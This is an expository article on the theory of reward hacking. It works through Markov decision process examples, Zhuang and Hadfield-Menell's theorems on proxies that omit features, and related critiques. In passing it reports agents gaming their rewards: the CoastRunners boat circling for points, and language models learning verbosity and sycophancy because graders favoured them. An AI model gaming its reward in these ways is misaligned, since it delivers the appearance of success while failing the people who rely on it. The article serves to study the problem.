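# Reward hacking in theory: how optimising a proxy reward can make the true reward arbitrarily poor

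## True reward, proxy reward and what it means for them to come apart

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial agent scores well on the measure its designer gave it but does badly at what the designer wanted. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Hardly anyone can write down everything they want from a robot, a recommendation system or a chatbot, so the reward is usually a stand-in for the real goal. The theory of reward hacking is about what happens to the real goal as the agent gets better at the stand-in.

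The best-known case is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for advancing around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. The learning itself had worked, because the points for targets had made circling the optimal behaviour (DeepMind, 2020).

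The idea predates research on reward hacking. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Later writers shortened this to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Economists who study contracts describe the same problem when an employer pays workers for the part of a job it can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies their principal-agent model to designers and machines.

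### A robot with two battery levels

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a starting state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates the setting with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. A simplified version has two states, charged and low, and the robot starts out charged. When charged, it can wait, which changes nothing, or search, which finds one can and drains the battery to low. When low, it can recharge, which finds no can and returns it to charged, or search, which finds a can but kills the battery. A member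 of staff then has to rescue the robot, and it begins the next step low.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies are usually compared by their return, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also sets a rough horizon on the order of 1/(1 − discount factor), or about ten steps for this robot (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

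There is a second way to compute the return, and much of the later theory rests on it. Count how often a policy takes each action in each state, with the same discount on later occasions. These are the policy's visit counts (some papers call them occupancy measures). A robot that searches when charged and recharges when low will search at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its count for searching while charged is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, which comes to about 5.3. It recharges at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives 0.9 times as much, or 4.7. The two add up to 10. They do so for every policy, because the weights of all the steps together sum to 10, and a policy can only decide how to spread those ten units of discounted time. The return is then

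return of a policy = sum over all states s and actions a of (reward for a in s) × (visit count of a in s).

In words, it is a weighted sum of visit counts, with the rewards as the weights.

Suppose that the office manager values each can at 1 and each rescue at −2. Cans and rescues are features, which are measurable aspects of the world on which a reward may depend (some papers say "attributes"). The true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, is therefore +1 for searching while charged, 1 − 2 = −1 for searching while low, and 0 for anything else. But the engineer who programmed the robot thought only of cans, so the proxy reward, which the agent actually optimises, is +1 for every search in either state. Four policies compare as follows.

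| Policy | Wait, charged | Search, charged | Recharge, low | Search, low | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search when charged, recharge when low | 0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Search when charged, toss a coin when low | 0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Always search | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | −8 | 10 |

The middle four columns are the visit counts, which depend only on the policy and the environment. Changing the reward changes only the weights on these counts. The proxy's one faulty weight is on searching while low. It is too high by 2, so the proxy overstates any policy's return by twice the visit count in that column. The overstatement is 0 in the first two rows, 6.2 in the third and 18 in the last. An engineer who had only watched robots that recharge on time would find the proxy accurate. The error affects only policies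 that search while low, and maximising the proxy favours those policies because it rewards that action too highly.

Sutton and Barto warn designers that rewards should "truly indicate what we want accomplished", because a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them while losing the game. This advice is easy to follow for chess, but the theory starts from cases where nobody can follow it because, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

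### Where the mismatch comes from

The robot's engineer left out a feature that matters. Omitted features are the simplest source of mismatch and the one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy with even one omission eventually drives the designer's utility arbitrarily low. Their running example is a recommendation system whose designers can easily measure advertising revenue but can hardly measure a community's well-being. A proxy tends to leave out whatever is hard to measure, whether or not it is important.

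A proxy reward can also go wrong by including something irrelevant, even if it omits nothing that matters. This can happen when the reward is learned from preferences. The designer shows people (or a simulation of people) pairs of behaviours, asks which is better, and fits a reward function to the answers. The fitted function can depend on nuisance variables, which have no effect on the true reward but correlate in the training data with something that does. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted a reward in this way for a simulated robot arm that was supposed to reach a target. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort used. The learned reward also gave credit for the speed of a joint, and the arm that optimised it folded itself up and spun.

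The third approach makes no assumption about how the mismatch arose. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) take any two reward functions in any finite MDP, call one true and the other a proxy, and ask how their rankings of policies can differ. This covers omissions and nuisance variables, as well as faulty sensors, coding errors and graders that are easily fooled. That breadth is probably needed for large language models. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey models that learned to write at needless length or to agree with the user because their evaluators scored such answers highly, and point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. It would be hard to classify each of these cases as an omission or a nuisance variable.

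However, someone who assumes nothing about the form of the mismatch can show that two rewards disagree somewhere but can say little about how much harm the disagreement does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say much more about the harm because they make many assumptions about the world.

### Three questions to keep apart

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, regardless of how large the differences in value are. The proxy and true rewards in the robot example are hackable because they disagree about whether always searching is better than searching and recharging. Always searching scores 10 under the proxy and −8 under the true reward, while searching and recharging scores 5.3 under both.

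A proof that a reversal exists does not show how large the loss is. Suppose the manager sets the penalty for a rescue at 0.53 instead of 2. Always searching then has a true return of 10 − 9 × 0.53 = 5.23, against 5.26 for the policy that recharges. The proxy and the policy that maximises it are unchanged, and the reversal remains, but the loss shrinks from 13.3 to 0.03.

The size of a loss also depends on what it is compared with. The usual measure is regret, the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained. With rescues back at 2, the coin-tossing robot has a regret of 4.6, but its true return of 0.7 still makes it more useful than a robot that stands idle all day. The robot that always searches is worse than having no robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theorists often measure against the best possible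 performance and so cannot tell a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to measure gains and losses from a fixed reference policy, the one in use before optimisation begins.

The proxy and true rewards may rank two policies in opposite orders even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues deliberately set aside whether an optimiser would reach such policies. They ask when optimising a proxy *could* make behaviour worse, and they assume nothing about the path training takes because the results of current methods are hard to predict. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) instead defines reward hacking in terms of that path. A change from one policy to another induces reward hacking if the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

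By that definition, the robot does not hack its reward at first. Going from waiting to searching and recharging raises both returns from 0 to 5.3. After that, each small increase in the probability of searching on a low battery raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, so a learner that keeps increasing the proxy return will bring the true return down to −8. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares this pattern to an exam. Scores normally go with knowledge of the subject, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their scores and teaches them nothing. Optimisation pressure is how far a policy has moved towards maximising the proxy. If the engineer had stopped training at the second row of the table, the office would have the best possible robot despite the proxy's serious flaw.

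### What "arbitrarily poor" can mean

The robot's true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so optimising a proxy cannot literally make its true reward arbitrarily low, although theorists often state their results that way. The worst any policy could do is collect −1 at every step for ever, which gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. More generally, *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if no reward exceeds R in size, no policy's value exceeds R/(1 − discount factor) in size. The values of the robot's policies can therefore differ by at most 20, and always searching, with a value of −8, is already close to the minimum of −10.

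The loss can grow without limit only if some part of this set-up changes, such as the range of the rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that the only constraint on a reward function is typically that it be bounded, and the bound may be of any size. Imagine a series of offices in which a rescue subtracts 2, then 20, then 200 from the true reward. The robot that always searches then has a true return of −8, −170 and −1,790, while the one that recharges stays at 5.3 throughout. The rewards in each office have a lower bound, since a finite list has a smallest entry, but no single lower bound holds for the whole series. The value of a can stays at 1 throughout because multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would also produce large losses, but without changing anyone's preferences.

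The other possibility is to keep rewards between −1 and 1 and let the discount factor approach 1. The lowest possible return is −100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and −1,000 at 0.999. This is a weaker kind of "arbitrarily poor", because good policies also gain from the longer future, and the loss relative to the length of the horizon hardly changes.

In both series, the claim is that for any level of loss, there is an environment in which the loss is at least that large. The loss in any single environment can still be limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has the same form. Each feature in their model has a lowest possible value, and for any level of utility, optimising the proxy brings utility to that level or below if the lowest value of a feature that the proxy omits is low enough.

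## Proxies that leave out some of what matters

A designer can omit a feature because they think of two tasks as one. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a person who asks a robot to get coffee but doesn't mention that they also want it not to make a mess.

Leaving out relevant features is harder to recover from than including irrelevant ones, at least in a simulation from the same thesis. A robot received orders from a person who sometimes chose the wrong action. It used the orders to estimate the person's preferences, which depended on ten features, and it overrode an order whenever its estimate favoured another action. Some versions of the robot also considered up to ten irrelevant features. They did worse at first, but after 100 orders they had learned to ignore the extra features and no longer did worse. Versions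 that lacked some of the ten relevant features kept overriding good orders, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. More data did not help them, because they could not represent the missing features.

That robot was still learning what the person wanted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a harsher case, where the designer chooses an incomplete proxy once and an optimiser then pursues it indefinitely.

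### The model

Their model scores states of the world directly, without policies or discounting. The true utility of a state serves as the true reward. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the designer cares about.

- The true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so more of any feature is better if the others stay the same.
- A state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so more of anything uses up more of some limited resource.
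- Each feature i has a floor bᵢ below which it cannot fall. A state is feasible if it is affordable and respects all the floors.
- The proxy utility depends on only J of the features, where J is smaller than L. It is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those J features.
- The optimiser starts from a feasible state and moves continuously through feasible states. It brings proxy utility up to its supremum, meaning the lowest ceiling that no feasible state exceeds, or raises it for ever if there is no ceiling.

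Hadfield-Menell thinks of the floors as limits from outside the system, such as regulation or users who change their behaviour when things get bad. The results assume that the optimiser succeeds, so they concern the long run. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that they imply nothing about how quickly it succeeds.

To illustrate the theorems, suppose a household has two units of money to divide between food and medicine. Its utility is ln(food) + ln(medicine), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of spending on a good adds the same utility, so the first money spent on medicine matters far more than the last. The two features are the two logarithms, and the constraint is that total spending cannot exceed 2. The household starts with one unit on each good, which is the best possible split and gives a utility of 0. The proxy is ln(food) alone. It also starts at 0, and it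 can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, because the household has only two units to spend.

### Omitted features fall to their floors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already warned informally that a system that optimises only some of the variables people care about will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem identifies which extreme those other variables reach.

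**Theorem 1.** If the optimiser's path converges to a state s\*, then every omitted feature is at its floor in s\*.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some omitted feature k is above its floor in s\*. Lowering k slightly, without going below the floor, leaves proxy utility unchanged because the proxy does not depend on k. It also lowers C, which is strictly increasing in every feature, and so frees some of the resource. Since C is continuous, the freed resource is enough for a small increase in one of the included features. The resulting state is feasible and has higher proxy utility than s\*, which contradicts the assumption that proxy utility is at its supremum in s\*.

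Neth describes a similar case, in which a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The count doesn't measure originality or significance, which take time to achieve, so members can raise it by spending that time on another version of the same paper.

The proof does not use the true utility function, so Theorem 1 cannot show by itself that anyone ends up worse off. In another of Neth's examples, people care about happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Optimisation ends with no beauty and a happiness of about 4.25. In a world that began with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. In a world that began with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would end at 4.32 and utility at −5.68, so utility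 would fall heavily in both worlds. The optimiser behaves the same way in all these cases, and the harm depends on how far the omitted feature can fall.

### When the loss has no limit

For any number u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the problem u-costly if optimising the proxy is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower. The formal definition has two parts because proxy utility can either converge to its supremum or repeatedly come arbitrarily close to it without converging.

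- If proxy utility converges to its supremum, then true utility must eventually settle at or below u. (Neth writes this as lim sup U ≤ u, which avoids assuming that true utility itself converges.)
- If proxy utility only keeps returning towards its supremum, then true utility must keep returning to u or below, which is written lim inf U ≤ u.

**Theorem 2.** The following two statements are equivalent.

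- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every proxy of the kind described above and every feature k that it omits, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is closed (it contains its own boundary) and bounded (it has finite extent). The set here is always closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that any state far enough from the present one, in any direction, must either require more resources than are available or have utility below u.

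Neth points out that the definition of this set does not include the floors. Without them, the states within the budget extend downwards without limit, because lowering a feature never takes a state over budget. Only the requirement that utility be at least u can bound the set from below. The condition therefore fails for any utility function that is itself bounded below.

The household example satisfies this condition. For u = −4, a split has a utility of at least u when food times medicine is at least e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. With two units to spend, this requires at least 0.0092 units of each good, so both logarithms lie between about −4.69 and ln 2. The set is therefore bounded, and the same reasoning works for every other u.

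The proof that compactness leads to unlimited loss has five steps. The numbers in brackets are for the household with u = −4, where the logarithm of medicine cannot fall below −5.

1. Call a state acceptable if it is affordable and its utility is at least u. If no acceptable state respects the floors, every feasible state is already worse than u and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, since the acceptable states form a compact set, the omitted feature k has a lowest value among them. Let B be that value (−4.69).
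2. Suppose that the floor under k is below B (−5 is below −4.69). Among the acceptable states that respect the floors, one has the highest proxy utility, because a continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum. (The household spends 1.9908 on food and 0.0092 on medicine, for a proxy utility of 0.6885.)
3. In this state, feature k is still above its floor. The exchange from Theorem 1 is therefore available: lower k slightly and spend what this frees on an included feature. The new state is feasible and has higher proxy utility.
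4. The new state cannot be acceptable, because the old one had the highest proxy utility of all the acceptable states. The supremum of proxy utility over all feasible states is therefore higher than any acceptable state can reach (0.6898 against 0.6885).
5. An optimiser that approaches the supremum must at some point exceed the best acceptable value. Whenever proxy utility is above that value, true utility is below u. If proxy utility converges to the supremum, true utility stays below u from some moment on.

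Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write only that the floor must be "sufficiently small". Choosing B as in step 1 makes the result a little stronger, because this B depends on the utility function, the constraint, u and the omitted feature, but not on the proxy. If every feature in some world has a floor below its own B, then every incomplete proxy brings true utility below u in that world, whichever features the designer chose to include and however the designer combined them. The route does not matter either, since step 5 uses nothing about the optimiser except that it approaches the supremum. A single low floor under any one omitted feature is enough. (Neth's restatement has "some" omitted feature where the original has any, but the proof supports the original.)

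The following table shows where the household ends up for different floors under the logarithm of medicine.

| Floor | Spent on food | Spent on medicine | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 1.993 | 0.007 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 1.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

Lowering the floor from −5 to −10 more than doubles the loss and raises the proxy by less than 0.004. Most of the damage comes when proxy utility is already near its maximum. When the household spends 1.9 on food and 0.1 on medicine, proxy utility is 0.64 and true utility is −1.66. Pursuing the remaining 0.05 or so of proxy utility can reduce true utility by any amount.

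The theorem also allows for cases where utility rises before it falls. A household that started with 0.2 units on food and 1.8 on medicine would have a utility of −1.02. Optimising for food would first raise utility to 0, at the equal split, and then lower it, as with the training of the can-collecting robot.

### The other direction

If the acceptable states are unbounded, there is at least one incomplete proxy that can be optimised without making true utility arbitrarily low. Neth gives an example with two features, a true utility of x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5. Suppose the proxy is y, which omits x. The optimiser gives up x to get more y, and each unit exchanged raises true utility by 1, since it loses 1 from x and gains 2 from y. Lowering the minimum value of x from 0 to −10 therefore raises the final true utility from 10 to 20.

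Incomplete proxies are still unsafe in that world. If the proxy is x, the optimiser gives up y instead, and each exchange loses 2 units of true utility to gain 1. True utility ends at −5 if the floor of y is −10, and at −95 if the floor is −100. When the compactness condition fails, leaving features out of the proxy may be harmless if the designer happens to include the right ones, but the loss can still be unlimited if the designer chooses the wrong ones.

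Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general statement by constructing a proxy and a path along which proxy utility rises towards its supremum while true utility keeps returning to at least u. They check that the states on this path satisfy the resource constraint, but not that they lie above the floors, although some features may have to fall without limit along the way. This half of the equivalence is therefore less secure, but the case against incomplete proxies depends only on the other half.

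### A shared budget with diminishing returns

Compactness is an awkward condition to check, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more concrete condition that implies it. It uses what they call the sensitivity of a feature:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The first term is the utility gained from a small increase in the feature, and the second is the resource that increase uses. Sensitivity is therefore marginal utility per unit of resource. For the household, the sensitivity of each good is 1 divided by the amount spent on it. Both sensitivities start at 1. When the household spends 1.9 on food and 0.1 on medicine, the sensitivity of food is 0.53 and that of medicine is 10. Moving another penny from medicine to food then loses about nineteen times as much utility as it gains.

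**Proposition 1.** The compactness condition in Theorem 2 holds if all of the following are true.

1. The sensitivity of each feature never rises as the feature increases, and it tends to 0.
2. U and C are additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one feature apiece.
3. There is some positive number η such that ∂C/∂sᵢ is at least η for every feature, everywhere.

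These conditions are easier to understand after a change of units. Since C is separable, it can be written as c₁(s₁) + … + c_L(s_L) − R, where R is the total amount of resource. Now measure each feature by the amount of resource it uses, rᵢ = cᵢ(sᵢ). The constraint becomes

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L ≤ R,

which is an ordinary budget shared between the features. Utility becomes a sum of terms vᵢ(rᵢ), each giving the utility from spending rᵢ on feature i. By the chain rule, the slope of vᵢ is the marginal utility of the feature divided by its marginal resource use, and this is its sensitivity. Condition 1 is then the economist's familiar assumption of diminishing marginal utility. Each extra unit of resource spent on a feature brings no more utility than the one before, and eventually almost none.

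These units also make it easier to see why the loss is unlimited. As the optimiser moves resources to the included features, the utility gained from each further unit shrinks towards zero. The utility lost by taking a unit from an omitted feature does not shrink, because that feature is becoming scarcer. From some point on, the loss per unit exceeds the gain by at least a fixed margin. Condition 3 guarantees that the optimiser never runs out of units to move, since lowering a feature by 1 always frees at least η of the resource.

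Condition 3 lets the optimiser extract resources from a neglected feature for ever, as if a household could go deeper and deeper into debt on medicine and spend the proceeds on food. The household in the example has only one unit of medicine money to move, and each further cut frees less as spending approaches zero. The example therefore fails condition 3, but it meets the compactness condition of Theorem 2 directly, because the logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero. So loss can be unlimited when the optimiser moves an unlimited amount of resource and each unit moved does the same harm, or when it moves a limited amount and the harm per unit keeps growing.

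Hadfield-Menell attributes the result to diminishing returns and shared resources: the benefit of diverting resources to the proxy's features eventually becomes smaller than the utility lost elsewhere. An anonymous conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell complained that the result depends heavily on the assumptions that everything is strictly increasing. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without it. That is a fair description of the mathematics, which is short, but it is not obvious beforehand that diminishing returns and shared resources are enough, or that the result covers every choice of features at once.

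### Fixed effort

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a milder conclusion with their model of employers who pay for the measurable part of a job. Hadfield-Menell recounts their example of teachers, who may do better work on a fixed salary than on one tied to test scores, because the tests do not measure harder goals such as creative problem-solving.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluator measures. Each quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate, and zero effort gives zero quality. The agent gives some weight to the evaluator's score and the rest to what the designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that the unmeasured qualities never receive more effort than the designer would choose,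 and that the total value to the designer is strictly below the best possible.

The loss in this model has a limit, because no quality can fall below zero. The household's loss would also be limited if its utility were ln(1 + food) + ln(1 + medicine), because having no medicine would then contribute 0 instead of minus infinity. The equal split would give a utility of 1.39, and spending everything on food would give 1.10. Optimising the proxy would therefore reduce utility by at most 0.29, even though the budget is the same and returns still diminish.

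Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations leave out more as agents acquire more tools. Each pair of tools that interact adds a quality to check, such as whether the agent used them in the right order. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and a hundred give at least 5,050. Evaluation budgets are unlikely to grow that fast, so the share of qualities that the evaluator measures tends to zero. This part of the argument is plausible, but their model does not support their further conclusion that the distortion must keep growing as the measured share shrinks.

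Suppose, for instance, that an agent divides ten units of effort among ten equally valuable qualities, that each quality equals ln(1 + effort), and that the agent gives equal weight to the score and to the designer's goal. The loss is 0.18 if one quality goes unmeasured, 0.59 if five do and 0.26 if nine do. It is lower with nine than with five because the score draws extra effort only to the one measured quality, and diminishing returns limit how much the agent puts there. If the agent cared only about the score, the loss would grow with each additional unmeasured quality.

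### Including everything with the wrong weights

A designer who included every feature could still combine them badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase in the same features as the true utility but trade them off at different rates. It assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded and considers its Pareto frontier, the states in which no feature can increase without another decreasing. The paper proves that there is a proxy of this kind whose optimisation is certain, in the limit, to bring true utility down to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility that low.

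In their example, an AI runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. A proxy can increase with both and still reach its maximum when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is as low as possible.

Every proxy that omits a feature with a low enough floor fails, but for proxies that include all the features, Cross and colleagues show only that a bad one exists. They stress that they have not shown how likely anyone is to end up with it. In the household example, every split that uses the whole budget lies on the frontier, so a sufficiently lopsided proxy can do as much harm as one that ignores medicine. If the proxy gives the logarithm of food 100 times the weight of the logarithm of medicine, the household spends 1.98 on food and 0.02 on medicine, for a true utility of −3.24. If it gives food only three times the weight, the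 household spends 1.5 and 0.5, and its true utility is just 0.29 below the maximum.

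## What the omitted-feature theorem assumes and how to escape it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees unlimited loss only when all of its premises hold. Some omitted feature must have a low enough minimum, trading one feature for another must eventually stop being worthwhile, every feature must draw on a shared resource, and the optimiser must pursue one fixed proxy without stopping early. If any premise fails, the loss may be limited or absent.

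### How far utility can fall

Suppose the household with two units of money values food and medicine at the square root of what it spends on each, instead of the logarithm. Returns still diminish, and the value of an extra penny of medicine still grows without limit as spending on medicine approaches zero. But an equal split gives a utility of 2, and spending everything on food gives √2, or about 1.41. Pursuing food alone lowers the household's utility by at most 0.59, because a square root, unlike a logarithm, cannot fall below 0.

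It is hard to tell which kind of utility a household has by asking which splits it prefers. Food multiplied by medicine ranks every split the same way as the sum of their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But as medicine runs out, the product only falls from 1 at the equal split to 0, while the sum falls without limit. This affects which gambles the household accepts if it maximises expected utility. With 0.2 units on food and 1.8 on medicine, the product is 0.36. A household that values the product would swap this split for a 90 percent chance of the equal split and a 10 percent chance of no medicine, because that gamble is worth 0.9 on average. If it valued the sum of the logarithms instead, it would refuse any gamble that could leave it with no medicine. So the claim of unlimited loss depends on a strong assumption about attitudes to risk.

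Neth objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest value, even though a proxy can surely do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacement conditions that depend only on how true utility ranks the states.

- **Minimal Balance.** Every feasible state with the highest true utility has some omitted feature above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted feature starts above its floor, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the starting state.

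By Theorem 1, an optimiser that converges pushes all the omitted features to their minimum values. Under Minimal Balance, it then fails to reach the best state, and under Actual Balance, it ends in a worse state than it started in. Neither condition determines the size of the loss, but both are easier to believe than compactness. Members of a university department can think that a flood of trivial papers would be worse than the department's present output without thinking that it would be infinitely bad.

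### Features that do not compete

The compactness condition also fails when features trade at a constant rate. Let true utility be s₁ + s₂ and let the constraint be s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. An optimiser that maximises s₁ alone pushes s₂ to its floor, as Theorem 1 requires. But if that floor is −1,000, then s₁ rises to 1,000 and true utility ends at 0, the highest value the constraint allows. Lowering the floor doesn't change this result, because each unit of s₂ given up allows one more unit of s₁, which is worth just as much. With a utility of s₁ + 2s₂, the case Neth describes, lowering the floors reduces true utility without limit if the proxy is s₁ but raises it if the proxy is s₂. Constant rates are probably rare over large changes in the features, since most things people value become less urgent as they become plentiful.

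The theorem also assumes that increasing any feature always uses up some of the shared resource. If an insurer covered the household's medicine but would not pay for food, an optimiser maximising food would gain nothing by cutting medicine.

Some features also support one another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. The theorem's conclusion fails if features support one another strongly enough. If members of the household cannot work when they are ill, some spending on medicine pays for itself, so an optimiser that maximises only food will keep buying medicine. But it will buy only as much as the food supply requires, which may be far less than the household wants.

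Neth points out that the first theorem does not require true utility to increase in the proxy's features. When features compete, the theorem therefore applies even to a proxy made up entirely of things nobody values. If people value x, the proxy is y, and both use the same resource, then optimising y drives x to its minimum, even if x and y used to rise together.

### The content recommendation example

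Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the model requires A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The proxy contains only A and B. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, and the same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of features. They attribute this to Theorem 2.

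The paper does not state the floors, but zero is a natural choice. The following table shows where full optimisation leads if the floors are zero and the proxy is the sum of the features it includes. The state (1, 1, 7, 7), which like the paper's starting point is high in diversity and well-being, has a true utility of 16. The state (2, 2, 2, 2) leaves most of the budget unused and has a true utility of 8.

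| Features in the proxy | Final value of each included feature | Final true utility | Change from (1, 1, 7, 7) | Change from (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 | −6 | +2 |
| Two | 7.07 | 14.1 | −1.9 | +6.1 |
| Three | 5.77 | 17.3 | +1.3 | +9.3 |
| All four | 5 | 20 | +4 | +12 |

Optimising a two-feature proxy ends at a true reward of 14.1 from any starting point. The optimum is 20, so the proxy can lower the true reward by at most 5.9, and whether it does any harm depends on the starting point. The paper's curves are right for a system that begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, but a system that begins with a little of everything gains from the same proxy.

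Lower floors would not make the loss unlimited. A diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3, since both have a square of 9, so an optimiser that pushed diversity below zero would have less left for revenue. It stops at zero, and true utility ends at 14.1 whether the floor is 0 or −1,000. The compactness condition holds, because the feasible states form a ball of radius 10. But the theorem also assumes that the constraint increases in every feature, and this assumption fails below zero, where the theorem needs it. If each feature is measured by the resource it uses, it contributes the square root of that amount, so the example is the square-root household again, with four goods and a budget of 100.

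It also shows how much the outcome depends on the optimiser maximising the proxy fully. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) and shifts resources evenly from C and D to A and B. True utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20 as the proxy rises from 2 to 10, then falls back to 16 as the proxy reaches 14. The last 0.14 of proxy utility lowers true utility by another 1.9. An optimiser too weak to make that last gain would leave the designers no worse off than at the start, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists limits on optimisation power among the proposed remedies for a misspecified objective.

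Neth's Actual Balance is stricter than necessary. It fails at (1, 1, 7, 7), because a state with no well-being can still be worth 17.3 if the other three features are in balance. The two-feature proxy still ends in a loss, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. For a loss, it is enough that the starting state is better than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted features are at their floors.

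### Workers and contracts

The economic models behind this work do not normally produce unlimited losses. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled partly measurable jobs to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. George Baker reached a related conclusion in 1992, that pay based on a performance measure systematically distorts the work if the measure correlates imperfectly with the employer's goal.

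An employer can respond by weakening the incentive. This helps because workers care about things other than pay, including how much effort they make, and a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches. It would not help the designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because the optimiser maximises only the proxy. Halving every reward would not change how it ranks states, and so would not change its behaviour. Also, a worker who neglects a task stops putting effort into it, whereas the optimiser can reduce a neglected feature and use the resources this frees to increase the proxy.

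Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what happens in every circumstance, but hardly any real contract does. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that both parties take for granted, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten. People leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, and because courts could not verify some of the things they care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each reason in reward design and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

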